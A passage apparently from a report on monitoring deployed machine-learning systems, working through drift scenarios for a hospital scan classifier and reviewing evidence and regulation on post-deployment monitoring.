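The brightness threshold is a guess, but the uncertainty threshold can be calculated from the tolerated error rate of 8%. In the earlier example, 2% of type A scans and 50% of type B scans have high uncertainty. The error rate reaches 8% when type B makes up 20% of scans, so the threshold for the share of scans with high uncertainty is $0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 11.6\%$. The last check has a false-alarm rate of about 4% when the true error rate is exactly 8%.

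| | Case 1: new scanner | Case 2: more type B | Case 3: same images, more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan counts | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Brightness gap | 0.19, alarm | 0.08 | 0 |
| Share with high uncertainty | 6.8% | 16.4%, alarm | 6.8% |
| True error rate | 6% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Chance of an alarm from the labeled sample | Almost zero | About 62% | About 77% |

In case 1, the scan counts and the brightness gap trigger alarms at the same time, so the hospital quickly identifies the new scanner as the cause. If the classifier gets 48 of the 800 labeled scans wrong, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 7.6%. The hospital keeps the classifier and adds images from the new scanner to the brightness reference.

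In case 2, the uncertainty monitor raises an alarm, but the brightness monitor does not. The labels show that the error rate on each scan type has not changed, so retraining on the same data would probably not help. The hospital can send some type B scans to radiologists instead. If the radiologists made no mistakes, reading about 830 of the 3,000 type B scans would bring the average error rate down to 8%.

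In case 3, only the labeled sample can raise an alarm, and it has about a 23% chance of missing the problem at the first review and about a 5% chance of missing it at two reviews in a row. The hospital could also learn of the change directly, because doctors have revised a diagnostic criterion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, lists changes in clinical protocols among the signals a hospital should watch, along with software updates and clusters of clinician overrides. If every protocol change triggered an audit, the hospital could label scans under the new criterion straight away and start retraining.

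### Evidence from deployed systems

There is little evidence on how well such procedures work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of these evaluate monitoring in live use, and 45 contain no formal evaluation. The review also found that detection is mostly automated, while people still do much of the work of configuring monitors, investigating alarms and responding.

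*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a three-month pilot that logged alarms from an AI system in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern. The system warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Clinicians complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the log showed that 16.5% of all alarms occurred in a patient's first hour on the unit. The hospital then stopped sending those alarms to doctors. These alarms were about patients rather than the model, but a similar log would let a monitoring team find out which of its alerts are useless. Some alarms in a suppressed class may be true, so a team should check the outcomes of a sample of suppressed cases.

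Regulators require or encourage monitoring but leave most of the method to the operator. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices, but the request puts no duties on manufacturers. In a review cited by Dolin and colleagues, only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. For banks, the US supervisory guidance SR 11-7 called for comparing model outputs with actual outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of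 Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* points out that neither this guidance nor the EU AI Act specifies how to monitor a model while the outcomes are still unknown.
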